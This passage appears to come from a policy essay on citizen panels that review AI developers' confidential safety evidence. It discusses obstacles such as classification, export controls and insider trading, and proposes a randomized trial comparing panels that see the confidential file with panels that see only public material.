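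When a government classifies a test, the developer cannot show the panel the result. Standing members could apply for clearances when they join, but some would wait most of their term to get them. A cleared adviser might be allowed to confirm that the developer's public claim is consistent with the classified result. But if officials have classified the test's existence, no procedure can help, because the members will not know to ask about it.

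Fifteen residents of one country cannot speak for users everywhere. Adding foreign members would help, but export controls could bar a company from showing them some technical material. Anthropic lists these controls among its legal reasons for redacting reports. Panels in other countries could instead work from public documents and send questions that the home panel would have to put to the developer. People abroad would then influence what the panel asked but have no vote on its conclusions, and there is no good remedy for that while access depends on one company and one country's law.

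Members might also learn something that would move a company's share price. Anthropic's shares, for example, began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). American law forbids people to trade on important non-public information in breach of a duty of confidence, and signing a confidentiality agreement can create that duty. If a member told a relative about a delayed release and the relative traded on it, both could be in legal trouble.

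Insider trading has better remedies than the other problems. Members and their households would agree not to trade shares in the developer, its main rivals or its main suppliers from the day they join until some weeks after their last statement. The organiser would fix review dates a year ahead, so that investors could infer nothing from news of a meeting, and would publish each statement after the markets had closed. The ban would deter some volunteers, probably those with more savings, and the organiser would have to allow for this when balancing the draw.

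### A trial that could test the idea

The simplest way to find out whether secret information improves lay judgement is to give the same case to some panels with the information and to others without it. A developer could supply a case about a model it has since replaced. A leak would then do less harm, and the researchers would already know what happened after the model's release.

Comparing one pair of panels would prove little, because two groups of fifteen people can disagree for many reasons. The researchers could instead recruit 180 people through one lottery and divide them at random into twelve panels. Six would read the confidential file, and the other six, the public panels, would read only what the developer had published. All twelve would have the same training, hours and right to question the developer, but the developer would give the public panels only answers it was willing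 to publish. The public panels would need advisers who had never seen the file, because an adviser who had read it could reveal its contents through the questions they encouraged.

Each panel should hear two cases, one in which the confidential file is more worrying than the public account and one in which it is more reassuring. With a single case, the researchers could not tell whether access had made people better informed or just more severe. Evaluators who had read both files would choose the cases and write their own verdicts, which would serve as an imperfect standard of comparison.

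The researchers could measure:

- how each panel voted on each claim, and how far its verdicts were from the evaluators';
- how well members understood the evidence, using questions with known answers;
- how accurately they estimated the chance of later events that the press had not reported, such as whether the developer had to correct a safety claim within six months;
- whether their questions turned up anything that their advisers had not noticed;
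- how much a sample of the public trusted each statement, when told what the panel had seen;
- what each panel cost.

Twelve panels could detect only a large effect on verdicts. A split at least as lopsided as five confidential panels and one public panel rejecting a claim would occur by chance about 8% of the time. Individual answers before the deliberation would be more informative, because 90 people would sit on the confidential panels and 90 on the public ones.

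Researchers would learn almost nothing about leaks from the trial. Even if none of the 90 members with access leaked anything for a year, each member's chance of leaking could still be about 3% a year. The trial also could not show whether a panel can change a developer's mind, because the model would already have been released and replaced. Staff could say which recommendations they would have followed, but they would not have to act on their answers.

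If both kinds of panel reached much the same verdicts, lay people could judge what developers already publish, without the expense of secrecy, at least in cases like those tested. If the confidential panels' verdicts were closer to the evaluators', that would be the first direct evidence that access improves lay judgement. If their verdicts differed from the other panels' but were no closer to the evaluators', the file, or the people who explained it, had probably misled them.
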